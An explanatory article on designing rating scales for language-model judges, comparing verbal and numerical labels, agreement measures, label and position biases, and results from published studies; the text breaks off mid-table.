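# Verbal and numerical rating scales for language-model judges, and how two scales in one prompt get confused

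## What a judge is asked for when it rates a text

A judge is a language model prompted to rate a text, usually one written by another language model. Researchers use judges to score summaries, translations, chatbot replies and answers to open questions. People can also rate these texts, but this is expensive at scale, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, point out that older automatic measures capture the quality of such texts poorly. One of these measures is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text.

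*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes pairwise comparison, where the judge picks the better of two responses, from pointwise scoring, where it gives a single response an absolute score. In either case, the prompt may include a reference answer for comparison. Only pointwise scoring requires a rating scale, which someone has to choose.

### The parts of a judge prompt

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) prints a short prompt used with 17 judges whose weights are openly downloadable. The prompt first states the task, which is to rate a news summary. It then gives an integer scale from 1 to 5, "where 1 is very poor and 5 is excellent", and the aspect to rate (coherence, consistency, fluency or relevance), with a written criterion for that aspect. The source article and the summary follow, and the last instruction is to return only one number.

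That last instruction sets the output format, which the software around the judge depends on. In this case a program took the first valid integer from the reply and queried the model once more if it found none. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, also retries malformed replies and reports those that stay unreadable as failures.

Output formats are easy to write badly. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a summarisation prompt that tells the judge to return five scores in JSON, a structured format with named fields, and then to return "only a single number". No reply can satisfy both instructions, and different models may well resolve the conflict differently.

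### Labels, points, range, anchors and direction

A scale's labels are the ratings the judge may give. A verbal scale has words for labels, such as Unacceptable, Poor, Fair, Good and Excellent, and a numerical scale has numbers. The range is the span from the lowest label to the highest, and the number of points is how many different ratings the scale allows. Either can change without the other. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tried scales from 1 to 7 and from −3 to 3, which have different ranges but seven points each. Li and colleagues let their raters use fractions on a scale from 0 to 5, which gave it far more than six points.

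An anchor is a description of what a point on a scale means. Some prompts have no anchors. The base prompt in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 to 10 without defining a 6, for example, or even indicating that 10 is the best score. By contrast, *SpineBench* (2025), a medical benchmark, grades reports on a scale that gives every point a number, a word and a description. For relevance, 5 is "Excellent" and means the report has no irrelevant content, while 1 is "Unacceptable" and means the report is irrelevant throughout or rests on wrong assumptions. This scale is both verbal and numerical, so the two kinds can overlap.

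When a scale describes every score in words, the choice of numbers should matter very little. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, describe the numbers as arbitrary indices for the descriptions. If so, a judge that reads "5 = Excellent" and a judge that reads "1 = Excellent" should reach the same verdict on the same text, and only the digit should differ. Measurement is needed to find out whether real judges behave this way.

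The two rubrics in that example differ in direction, meaning which end of the scale is good. A high number is good on most quality scales. But in the toxicity prompt that Li and colleagues used, the judge rates "the toxicity level" of a text, so a high number is bad, and the judge has to infer this from the name of the aspect.

### Order and distance

Some sets of labels have no direction because they have no order. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) describes MQM, a scheme in which human raters mark the errors in a translation and give each one a category and a severity. The category is the kind of error, such as accuracy or fluency, and neither of these ranks above the other. The severity is minor or major, and major is worse. Both ratings are categorical because the rater picks from a fixed list, but only the severities form a scale.

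An ordinal scale only ranks its labels. Good is better than Fair, and Fair is better than Poor, but the two steps may differ in size. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences. Replacing Poor, Fair and Good with 2, 3 and 4 does not make an ordinal scale an interval scale, because the qualities those numbers represent may still be unevenly spaced.

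The distinction between ordinal and interval scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. His table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, assigns the median and rank-order correlation to ordinal scales and reserves the arithmetic mean for interval scales. Taken strictly, this would forbid averaging a judge's ratings from 1 to 5. Many researchers average ordinal ratings anyway, and statisticians have never generally accepted the prohibition. The usual defence of averaging is that the steps between ratings, though unequal, tend to be similar in size.

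### One summary with two errors

Suppose a town library puts up this notice:

> The town library will close on Monday 3 March so that builders can repair the roof. It will reopen on Thursday 6 March.

A language model summarises it as follows:

> The library closes on Monday 3 March for window repairs and reopens on Wednesday 5 March.

A judge has to rate a summary of a notice for faithfulness, or how closely it agrees with the notice. The summary has two errors. In it, the builders are repairing the windows instead of the roof, which hardly any reader will care about. Its reopening date is also a day too early, so some readers will arrive to find the door locked.

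Severity is a rating of how bad one particular error is. The overall score is a single rating of how good the whole text is on the stated aspect. A reasonable judge might rate the library summary like this:

| What the judge rates | Scale | Good end | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error "window repairs" | Severity, 1 to 5 | 1 | 2 |
| The error "Wednesday 5 March" | Severity, 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| The whole summary, for faithfulness | Unacceptable, Poor, Fair, Good, Excellent | Excellent | Fair |

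Another judge might reasonably choose Poor. The table also shows how easily the two kinds of rating could be confused. If the overall score also ran from 1 to 5, a 4 would mean a serious fault in the second row and a good summary in the third.

The overall score can be calculated from the severities only if there is a rule for combining them. MQM raters give no overall score, which is instead calculated by weighting the errors and runs from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic system that rates each error from 1 to 4, adds up the ratings, and only then makes the total negative so that higher is better. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), human raters instead mark each error as minor or major, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100 themselves, using the marked errors as a guide.

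Written definitions help with both ratings, up to a point. *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for collecting human ratings of translations, defines a minor error as one where style, grammar or word choice could be better, and a major error as a significant change of meaning or a passage that is hard to understand. The wrong reopening date is plainly major. The error about the windows fits neither definition well, because it changes the meaning but not significantly. *Pearmut*'s overall slider has its own anchors at 0, 33, 66 and 100 per cent, from "Nonsense" to "Perfect".

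Some severity scales cover more than single errors. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4 in half steps, and its anchor for 2.5 covers both an answer with "multiple wrong claims" and an answer with one central mistake. Such a rating is partly a judgment of the whole answer.

Anyone who writes a judge prompt has to decide whether the scale uses words or numbers, how many points it has, and which end is good. If the prompt asks for both severities and an overall score, as in *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025), the writer must also consider how the model handles two scales at once. Vaugrante and Hagendorff observe that researchers typically make such choices by intuition. They also cite an analysis of papers on text generation, which found that fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human ratings, so a poor choice can easily go unnoticed.

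### Comparing one set of ratings with another

Ratings on different scales need a common range before anyone can compare them. For a rating r on a scale from a to b, the rescaled rating is

z = (r − a)/(b − a),

which runs from 0 at the bottom of the scale to 1 at the top. A rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 gives (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, the same as a 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Dividing 4 by 5 would give 0.8, which is a mistake, because the lowest rating on this scale is 1 and not 0. The formula leaves direction as it was: the severity of 4 for the wrong reopening date also becomes 0.75, and there it is bad news. It also treats the steps as equal, which for an ordinal scale is an assumption. Li and colleagues rescaled ratings to the range from 0 to 1 in this way when they compared scales. Vaugrante and Hagendorff brought everything to a range from 1 to 7, where a 75 out of 100 becomes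 1 + 6 × 0.75 = 5.5.

There are several measures of how well a judge agrees with people, and they can disagree with each other. Suppose human raters give four summaries the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three invented judges rate the same summaries:

| Judge | Ratings | Rank correlation | Signed bias | Mean absolute error | Exact agreement | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.77 |
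| B | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.67 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined | +0.5 | 1.0 | 25% | 0.00 |

Rank correlation, here Spearman's, compares only the order of the texts. Judge A is always one point too high and still gets a perfect 1.0, because this measure is insensitive to a uniform shift, as *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) notes. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's rating and the human one, regardless of direction. The signed bias keeps the plus and minus signs, as the formulas in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) show, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Judge B therefore has zero bias, although all its ratings are wrong. All three judges have the same mean absolute error, including judge C, which cannot tell the summaries apart.

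Exact agreement is the share of texts on which the two ratings are identical. Judge C has the highest exact agreement, but by luck. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) prefers Cohen's kappa because it corrects for chance agreement. Kappa is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater uses each label. For judge C, p and e are both 25%, so kappa is zero.

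The intraclass correlation, or ICC, takes account of order and level together. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, describe reliability as the true variance divided by the true variance plus the error variance. In the version that demands absolute agreement, a difference in the raters' average level counts as error. For n texts and k raters, the formula that Li and colleagues use for a single rater is

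ICC = (T − E) / (T + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(R − E)),

where T measures the variation between texts, R the variation between the raters' average levels, and E the variation left over (all three are mean squares from an analysis of variance). With the human scores as one rater and judge A as the other, T is 3.33, R is 2 and E is 0, so the ICC is 3.33/(3.33 + 1) = 0.77. A second version, the consistency ICC, forgives a constant difference and would give judge A a perfect 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat a consistency figure larger than the absolute one as a sign of systematic bias between raters.

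An ICC also depends on how much the texts differ. If the human scores were 3, 3, 4 and 4 and the judge again gave one point too many each time, the ICC would fall to 0.40, though the judge's error is the same. In real data, Li and colleagues found almost the same average error on a scale from 0 to 5, about 10% of the range, for summaries and for pairs of sentences rated for similarity. But the ICC was 0.58 for the summaries and 0.91 for the sentence pairs. Koo and Li call values below 0.5 poor, up to 0.75 moderate, up to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent, so judge A would count as good even though all its ratings were wrong. They also recommend at least 30 varied samples and three raters.

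A constant offset does little harm when ratings are used to rank items, but a good deal when they are used to select items above a fixed score. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes this point about people who rate photographs of faces. Likewise, judge A would be a sound choice for finding the best of four summaries but a poor one for rejecting every summary below 3.

Another measure, repeat agreement, is how often a judge gives the same rating when the same prompt is run twice. Kim and colleagues measured it for seven judges on five benchmarks and found that it ranged from 64% to 98%, even with the randomness in the models' choice of words turned off. Low repeat agreement limits how closely a judge can agree with anyone else. High repeat agreement is only weak evidence of quality. Judge C, which gave only threes, would have a repeat agreement of 100%, and *Reliability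 without Validity* reports judges that were highly repeatable but strongly favoured responses in a particular position.

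## Why a model might find words easier than numbers

Kartáč and colleagues asked their judges for an overall score in words, from Unacceptable to Excellent, because of an "intuition" that language models may find adjectives easier to interpret than numbers. They did not test this. Their prompt explains only the lowest and highest labels, so a judge must distinguish Fair from Good by the ordinary meanings of the words. A sample evaluation in the paper still includes a number, giving the overall score as "Fair (3/5)".

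A model might plausibly find words easier than numbers because it learns from text in which people often call things poor, good or excellent. A 4 is a good mark out of 5 but a bad one out of 10, so its meaning depends on what the prompt tells the judge about the scale. On this view, the label "Excellent" gives the judge a rough idea of the level before it reads any description. This assumes that words already have a usable, graded meaning for the model before the prompt defines them, and that digits have little or none.

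### How a judge picks a label

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(l(y)) / Σ exp(l(k)),

where l(y) is the logit of token y and the sum runs over all the tokens. The software then takes the likeliest token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. A long label such as "Unacceptable" may consist of several tokens, in which case its probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces.

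Suppose a judge is rating the library summary, and its logits are 1 for Poor, 2 for Fair and 0 for Good, with everything else negligible. The probabilities are 24%, 67% and 9%, so the judge will probably answer Fair. Now suppose the judge also has a habit of writing "Good" that adds 2.5 to the logit for Good, whatever the text. The probabilities become 12%, 33% and 55%, and Good is now the most likely rating, although neither the summary nor the judge's reading of it has changed.

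Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, use a statistical model that separates such influences. It treats the pull of each option in a judge's list as a sum,

u = γ + β + α,

where γ is how well the level fits the text, β is the judge's leaning towards that level for any text, and α is its leaning towards the option's place in the list. If adjectives are easier to interpret, they should help through γ, by making the fit between text and level clearer. But a word can also have a β of its own, and any list of labels has an order.

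### What a word brings with it

There is good evidence that models learn how strong adjectives are. *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous* (Garí Soler and Apidianaki, 2020) studies BERT, an early language model that represents each word in context as a vector, or list of numbers. Subtracting a mild adjective's vector from an extreme one's gives a direction of increasing intensity. When averaged over many pairs, this direction successfully ranked other adjectives by intensity.

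*Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024) also tested whether models can identify adjectives that belong on the same scale. In one test, a model had to complete phrases such as "warm, if not …", where "hot" makes sense but "thin" does not. GPT-4's five suggestions included at least one word from the right scale in 27% to 54% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 8% to 37% for suggestions based on phrase counts from Google's Ngram corpus. The test was strict, since a sensible word counted as wrong if the dataset did not list it on that scale.

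A model can know a word's meaning without using it to choose a label. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, came closer to measuring whether models use meaning this way. They gave three small models twelve labelled sentences and one unlabelled sentence, for example about animals or food. The labels were invented words such as "foo" and "bar", the natural words "animal" and "food", or the natural words swapped. The researchers measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the examples support minus that of the other label.

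Natural words roughly tripled the margin, to 5.4 in two of the models and 4.9 in the third. A margin of 5.4 means that the model prefers the right label by about 220 to 1, against about 6 to 1 for a margin a third as large. Comparing natural with swapped labels shows where the increase came from:

R = (natural + swapped)/2 and P = (natural − swapped)/2.

R is the part of the margin that comes from the examples, and P is the part that comes from the meaning of the words. R was between 2.7 and 2.9, and P was between 2.2 and 2.7, so nearly half of the models' preference for the right label came from what the label already meant before the prompt.

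This result supports the hypothesis more directly than the work on adjectives does, but the setup was quite different from a judge prompt. The models had three to four billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions, and they chose between two topics, which have no order. The comparison was also with invented words such as "foo". A digit on a scale from 1 to 5 carries more meaning than an invented word, because a model can be expected to know that 4 lies between 3 and 5.

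### Where adjectives are vague

Rating words overlap. An excellent summary is also good, so the label Good would not be false. People often infer from a weaker word that the stronger one does not apply, but they do this more with some words than others. Lin and colleagues note that people tend to take "likely" to imply "not certain" but don't tend to take "good" to imply "not excellent". The models in their study reproduced these differences poorly, even though they contained a good deal of information about how strong the words are. Putting Good and Excellent side by side in a prompt should make the contrast clearer, but the prompt still needs to describe the boundary between them.

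"Fair" is worse because it can mean "just" or "middling". Some people also use it for work that is quite acceptable, while others use it for work that barely passes.

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) measured how finely one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, distinguishes words of degree. The model read instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and set a share of working time. Ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", produced only five different median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" each gave 50% in all 30 runs. "Moderately" gave 45%, lower than the values for the words Tabach had ranked as weaker, perhaps because the model took it as a call for restraint.

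The model's numbers largely followed Tabach's ranking of the words, with a rank correlation of 0.85. When the prompt also stated the current share, the words still produced very different numbers if that share was low, but the differences shrank as it rose. At a starting share of 75%, the median was 80% for all ten words. The model was turning words into numbers, whereas a judge turns a verdict into a word, and Tabach ranked the words without surveying human readers. Still, a verbal scale with several words close in meaning, such as Minor, Slight and Mild, may have fewer usable points than it appears to.

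### When the prompt gives a label a new meaning

A word's usual meaning helps the judge only if the prompt uses the word in that sense. A prompt might define Fair as "no more than one minor error", which is stricter than most people's idea of fair. If the judge keeps to the ordinary meaning, the definition has little effect.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested such conflicts with labels for political texts. They attached each category's definition to another category's name, so that the definition of a rally might appear under the name "march". A model that follows the prompt should then use the new name. In reports of American protests, the small model Mistral-7B used the new name for 10.8% of the texts and kept the original name for 55.8%. In a smaller test with 200 texts and one rearrangement, the larger Llama-3.3-70B used the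 new name for 24.5% and kept the original name for 57%.

Labelled examples had more effect than definitions. For reports of political violence in Pakistan, Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral the rearranged definitions together with labelled examples. The model scored 0.37 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, when the examples still used the old names, and 0.74 when they used the new ones. The categories had no order, and the experiment does not show why the models kept to the old names. Still, the result suggests that a judge prompt with an unusual standard for Fair should include a few texts rated by that standard.

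Examples do not always override a label's usual meaning either. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B eight examples of sentiment labelling. With correct labels, the model classified 92.5% of new sentences correctly. When "POS" and "NEG" were swapped in all the examples, it gave the true label for 47.4% and the swapped one for 52.6%, a nearly even split. The paper's main figure, an "override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped label, which is impossible.

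*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports a more encouraging result: all the models tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, could learn swapped labels from examples on text-understanding tasks. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Without examples, Krishna Kumar's model was right about 90% of the time, so at most a tenth of its answers would have matched the swapped labels. Eight examples raised that share to about half, which is a large increase but still leaves the model useless as a classifier.

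Words bring their ordinary meanings into a prompt, so whether they make better labels than numbers depends on how close the intended standard is to those meanings. A number might be easier to redefine, though reversing a numerical scale also causes problems.

### Digits have habits too

Digits carry associations from training, contrary to the other half of the hypothesis, which holds that they have almost none. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and satisfy users. The models rated translations from 0 to 9. Their scores were spread out before this training and clustered heavily around 8 afterwards. The clusters had similar shapes for different language pairs, although the distributions of human scores differed.

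Models whose ratings clustered more sharply tended to agree less with people. The trained versions were still usually the better judges, so training improved their ratings more than the clustering harmed them. The number 8 may have acquired its own meaning as a safe mark for decent work, which would make it more like an adjective than a blank symbol.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, looked for such preferences without giving the models any text to rate. They asked five small open models for a random integer within the range of a rating scale, using ten versions of the request, and averaged the probabilities of each number. An unbiased model would give all the numbers the same probability. Llama and Prometheus preferred the highest numbers, Gemma preferred both ends, and Qwen and Mistral tended towards 1.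 The preferences also changed with the range and, when the request followed a description of the rating task, with the task described.

The correction works directly on the logits. For each number y, Asato and colleagues computed

B(y) = log U(y) − log P(y),

where U(y) is the equal share that an unbiased model would give and P(y) is the measured probability. B is negative for a favourite number and positive for a neglected one. When the model later served as a judge, they added λB(y) to the logit of each number, with the strength λ chosen on separate data.

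With the task description included, the correction raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the other four models gained about 0.02 on average. On a third task, sentence relatedness, the average rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

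The correction did little for ratings of how helpful chatbot replies were. Most of the judges gave far too many 3s on a scale from 0 to 4, but the random-number test had shown no particular bias toward 3, so the correction made 3 even more likely. Evidently, a model's bias toward a number in that test can differ from its bias toward the same number when rating.

These studies show that numerical labels have a β, as defined in the formula above, but not that words have a smaller one. Krishna Kumar cites earlier work in which models were biased towards common words, and "Good" is much more common than "Unacceptable". Asato and colleagues measured only numbers, but their method would work equally well if the model were asked for a random word from the scale.

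### The same descriptions under different names

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the names of the levels matter when the descriptions stay the same. They used five judges and four benchmarks. Their basic prompt described five levels, numbered 1 to 5. In some versions they replaced the digits with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v. In others they kept the digits but listed the levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order.

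The table shows their results for BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with human ratings. The first three columns of figures give the share of scores that differed from the judge's scores under the basic prompt. The other four give the rank correlation with the human ratings.

| Judge | Changed: letters | Changed: Roman | Changed: 5 to 1 | Correlation: basic | Letters | Roman | 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
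| GPT-4o | 18.2% | 16.5% | 23.6% | 0.567 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.584 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9% | 19.5% | 24.2% | 0.534 | 0.541 | 0.518 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.1% | 28.9% | 28.6% | 0.542 | 0.535 | 0.514 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.5% | 33.0% | 46.2% | 0.509 | 0.484 | 0.481 | 0.522 |
| Mistral-Small | 25.4% | 21.8% | 31.0% | 0.507 | 0.510 | 0.511 | 0.538 |

Many individual scores changed, but mostly by a little. For GPT-4o with letters, the scores that changed moved by 1.2 points on average. The overall distribution of scores stayed much the same for every model except Qwen3-8B, so increases and decreases must have largely cancelled out.

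Random variation would also produce that pattern. Li, Dou and colleagues compared each version with a single run of the basic prompt, and they did not report how many scores change when the basic prompt is run again. They had turned off the randomness in the choice of tokens, but Kim and colleagues found repeat agreement as low as 64% under the same condition. A judge with 82% repeat agreement would change 18% of its scores even if the labels stayed the same. GPT-4o's 18.2% is therefore an upper limit on the effect of letters, and the true effect may be much smaller. Qwen3-8B's 46.2% is harder to explain as noise, particularly because the same judge changed only 30.5% of its scores with letters.

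No type of label clearly gave the most accurate scores. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, BiGGen Bench and FLASK, letter grades beat digits in five of the ten combinations of judge and benchmark and lost in the other five. Letters should have an advantage if judges need labels with a familiar meaning, since school reports use them. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 did better, raising the correlation for all five judges on BiGGen Bench and for three of them on FLASK, though most of the gains were small.

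Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional prompts, with letters, Roman numerals or a descending list. Their results justify trying such changes with a particular judge, but give little support for adopting them as a rule. The study did not include adjectives, so it settles nothing about them.

### The place of a label in the list

Listing the levels in descending order probably has an effect because choosing from a list of described levels is something like answering a multiple-choice question, and the judge may favour options in certain positions. This is hard to detect in an ordinary prompt because 5 is always last, so a judge that often answers 5 may be lenient or may favour the last option.

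Xu and colleagues separated a judge's leniency from its preference for certain positions in the list by asking for every rating ten times, with the levels in ten different orders. They rotated the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 through its five starting points and did the same with the reversed list, so that each level appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignores order should then choose each position 20% of the time, however lenient it is.

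When rating news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first place, choosing it 27.8% of the time. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each place close to 20% of the time. Since the prompts were identical, the direction of the bias must come from the model. Repeated runs are stronger evidence of this than a single run, because random changes alone would not keep favouring the same place.

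The order of the levels also affects which text ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate texts per prompt, once by their scores under the usual order and once by their average scores over all ten orders. The top candidate differed for 15% to 41% of the prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. When a prompt asked for ratings of several aspects at once, the order of the aspects also affected the scores, in the most extreme case moving the mean for one aspect by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

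Rewording the prompt helped only a little. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced the bias by 1%, and asking it to reason step by step reduced it by 8%. Writing the levels as running prose instead of a list increased the bias by 21%. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, helped most, reducing the bias by about a third.

Compared with ten runs in the usual order, averaging over several orders significantly improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never made it significantly worse. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. Xu and colleagues used only numbered levels, but a prompt that lists Unacceptable, Poor, Fair, Good and Excellent also puts them in an order, which could be varied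 and averaged over in the same way.

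## Choosing words or numbers for an overall score

Several researchers have compared word ratings with numerical ones directly, but mostly on models that are now several generations old. In *PrExMe!*, the largest of these comparisons, Leiter and Eger (2024) had seven open models rate translations and summaries without a reference text, using 720 prompts. The prompts combined ten output formats, 24 ways of stating the task (from neutral to threatening), and three structures: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked the model to describe its emotions before reasoning.

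Eight of the formats used numerical scales, ranging from "0 or 1" to "−100 to 100". The other two used verbal scales, one with "bad", "neutral" and "good", and the other with "catastrophic", "indifferent" and "marvelous".

### Different models, different results

Leiter and Eger measured agreement with human ratings mainly by Kendall's correlation. This is the share of text pairs that the judge and the human raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. Perfect agreement gives 1, and guessing gives about 0.

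For each model and task, they then examined the 2% of prompts with the highest correlations. Two of the ten formats used words, so roughly 20% of these top prompts would use words if the format made no difference. The table shows the actual share for five models, along with the format and correlation of the best prompt for each task in the first round.

| Judge | Top prompts using words | English to German | Chinese to English | Summaries |
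|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 90.2% | −1, 0 or 1 (0.273) | bad/neutral/good (0.306) | bad/neutral/good (0.442) |
| Tower-13B | 80.4% | catastrophic/indifferent/marvelous (0.284) | catastrophic/indifferent/marvelous (0.318) | bad/neutral/good (0.375) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 80% | bad/neutral/good (0.268) | bad/neutral/good (0.264) | bad/neutral/good (0.365) |
| Platypus2-70B | 21.7% | −100 to 100 (0.344) | −100 to 100 (0.364) | −100 to 100 (0.519) |
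| Orca-13B | 8% | −100 to 100 (0.289) | −1.0 to 1.0 (0.303) | −1.0 to 1.0 (0.468) |

The other two models, LLaMA3-8B and Nous-Hermes-13B, showed no clear trend. Leiter and Eger count Platypus2 among the models that favour numbers, but its 21.7% is close to chance.

Leiter and Eger tabulate only the best prompt for each model and task, so it is hard to tell how much the format mattered. A word format may have won narrowly or by a wide margin. Comparing the rows does not help, because Platypus2's high correlations may be due to the model rather than its numerical scale.

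The preferences persisted on new texts. In a second round, Leiter and Eger tested nine of the best prompts, five with words and four with numbers, on eleven further sets of human ratings. The best prompt for LLaMA3-70B used words on all eleven, as did the best prompt for Tower. Platypus2's used words on three and Orca's on one. Tower's result is weaker evidence for a preference for words than it looks, though, because Tower usually did best when it reasoned step by step, and all three ordinary step-by-step prompts in this round happened to ask for words.

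Leiter and Eger suggest that training data may explain part of the pattern, since Orca and Platypus2 were trained partly on the same data. If so, a preference for words or numbers is specific to each model, and a new model may not share it.

The formats differed in more than their use of words or numbers. The word scales always had three points, while the numerical ones had from two to 201 or more. The closest numerical match is the scale −1, 0, 1, but in its prompt 1 means a perfect text, −1 means any text with flaws, and 0 means the judge is undecided. A fluent translation with one clumsy phrase would therefore get −1 on this scale and probably "good" on the verbal one. The prompt for the scale from −5 to 5 mistakenly describes 0 as very bad, so the negative numbers have no clear meaning.

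The way the software extracted ratings from the replies may also have affected the results. It took the last label or number in each reply, and if it found none, it substituted the average of the other scores for that prompt, as it did for 12.7% of the replies in the first round. For LLaMA3-70B's best English–German prompt, which used −1, 0 and 1, the rank correlation was 0.31, but the Pearson correlation, which is sensitive to extreme values, was only 0.03. For Mixtral's word ratings of the same translations, both correlations were 0.30. The likeliest explanation is that some of the ratings extracted for LLaMA were numbers from elsewhere in its replies. A model could appear to rate better in words simply because the software could read its word replies more easily.

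The choice of words also matters. Switching from "bad, neutral, good" to "catastrophic, indifferent, marvelous" strongly changed which models came out best, whereas switching the numerical range from 0–100 to −100–100 changed it very little.

### Five stars or five phrases

Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, came closer to changing only the labels. Their method, GEMBA, uses GPT models to rate translations. Like Kartáč and colleagues, they suspected that giving scores might be unnatural for a language model, so they tried two prompts with five levels and two that asked for a score from 0 to 100.

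One of the five-level prompts asked for one to five stars and described each level. Two stars, for example, meant "Some meaning preserved, but not understandable". In the other prompt, the labels were phrases almost identical to these descriptions, so the judge had to reply with the whole phrase.

Kocmi and Federmann averaged the ratings for each translation system and checked how often GPT ranked two systems in the same order as professional human raters. They ran each prompt with and without a human reference translation. These are the results for the five models that were capable of the task:

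| Judge | Stars, with reference | Phrases, with reference | Stars, no reference | Phrases, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci-002 | 88.3% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.1% |
| ChatGPT | 85.0% | 87.2% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Davinci-003 | 85.8% | 85.4% | 83.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 89.4% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4 | 91.2% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 91.2% |

Stars won seven of the ten comparisons and phrases won two. But GPT-4, the strongest model, reached the same top accuracy with stars in one condition and with phrases in the other. The test covered 54 sets of translations in three language pairs, giving a few hundred pairs of systems to compare, so a gap of two percentage points is about ten system pairs at most. GPT-3.5-turbo's fall to 62% is far too large to dismiss as a difference of a few pairs.

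For rating individual texts, the results for single translations matter more, and on these GPT-4 did better with stars than with phrases. Averaged over the three language pairs, its Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.35 with stars and 0.25 with phrases when it had a reference translation, and 0.36 with stars and 0.34 with phrases when it had none.

A small difference in wording may have contributed to this. The fourth star level allowed for "possibly few grammar mistakes", while the corresponding phrase allowed for "minor issues", which could include small errors of meaning. The top level was "Perfect meaning and grammar" for stars and "Perfect translation" for phrases. Most of the translation systems were good, so many ratings would have depended on the choice between the top two levels.

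The clear advantage of phrases was that the models seldom got the format wrong. Out of 106,758 replies with a reference, ChatGPT gave 1,064 invalid star ratings but only 10 invalid phrases. Valid star ratings also came in many forms, such as "2", "two", "two stars" or a row of asterisks, and sometimes in the language of the translation. However, a valid reply can still be a poor rating. Without a reference, the older model Curie gave 86,593 invalid star ratings and only 15 invalid phrases, yet its ratings were little better than random.

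GEMBA used verbal descriptions in both prompts and did not test short adjectives. Stars also have a familiar meaning from product reviews. The experiment mostly shows that a number attached to a good description can work at least as well as the description alone.

### Words in place of missing descriptions

In *Beyond Yes and No*, Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023) had models judge how relevant a document was to a search query, then ranked 100 documents per query by the results. The three-point verbal scale was "Not Relevant", "Somewhat Relevant" and "Highly Relevant", and a four-point version added "Perfectly Relevant". The numerical scales ran from 0 to various upper limits, with no descriptions of the numbers.

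The table shows the average NDCG@10 over eight document collections. NDCG@10 is higher when a ranking puts the most relevant documents in its first ten places, and its maximum is 1.

| Model | Points | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN PaLM2 S | 3 | 0.499 | 0.477 |
| FLAN PaLM2 S | 4 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
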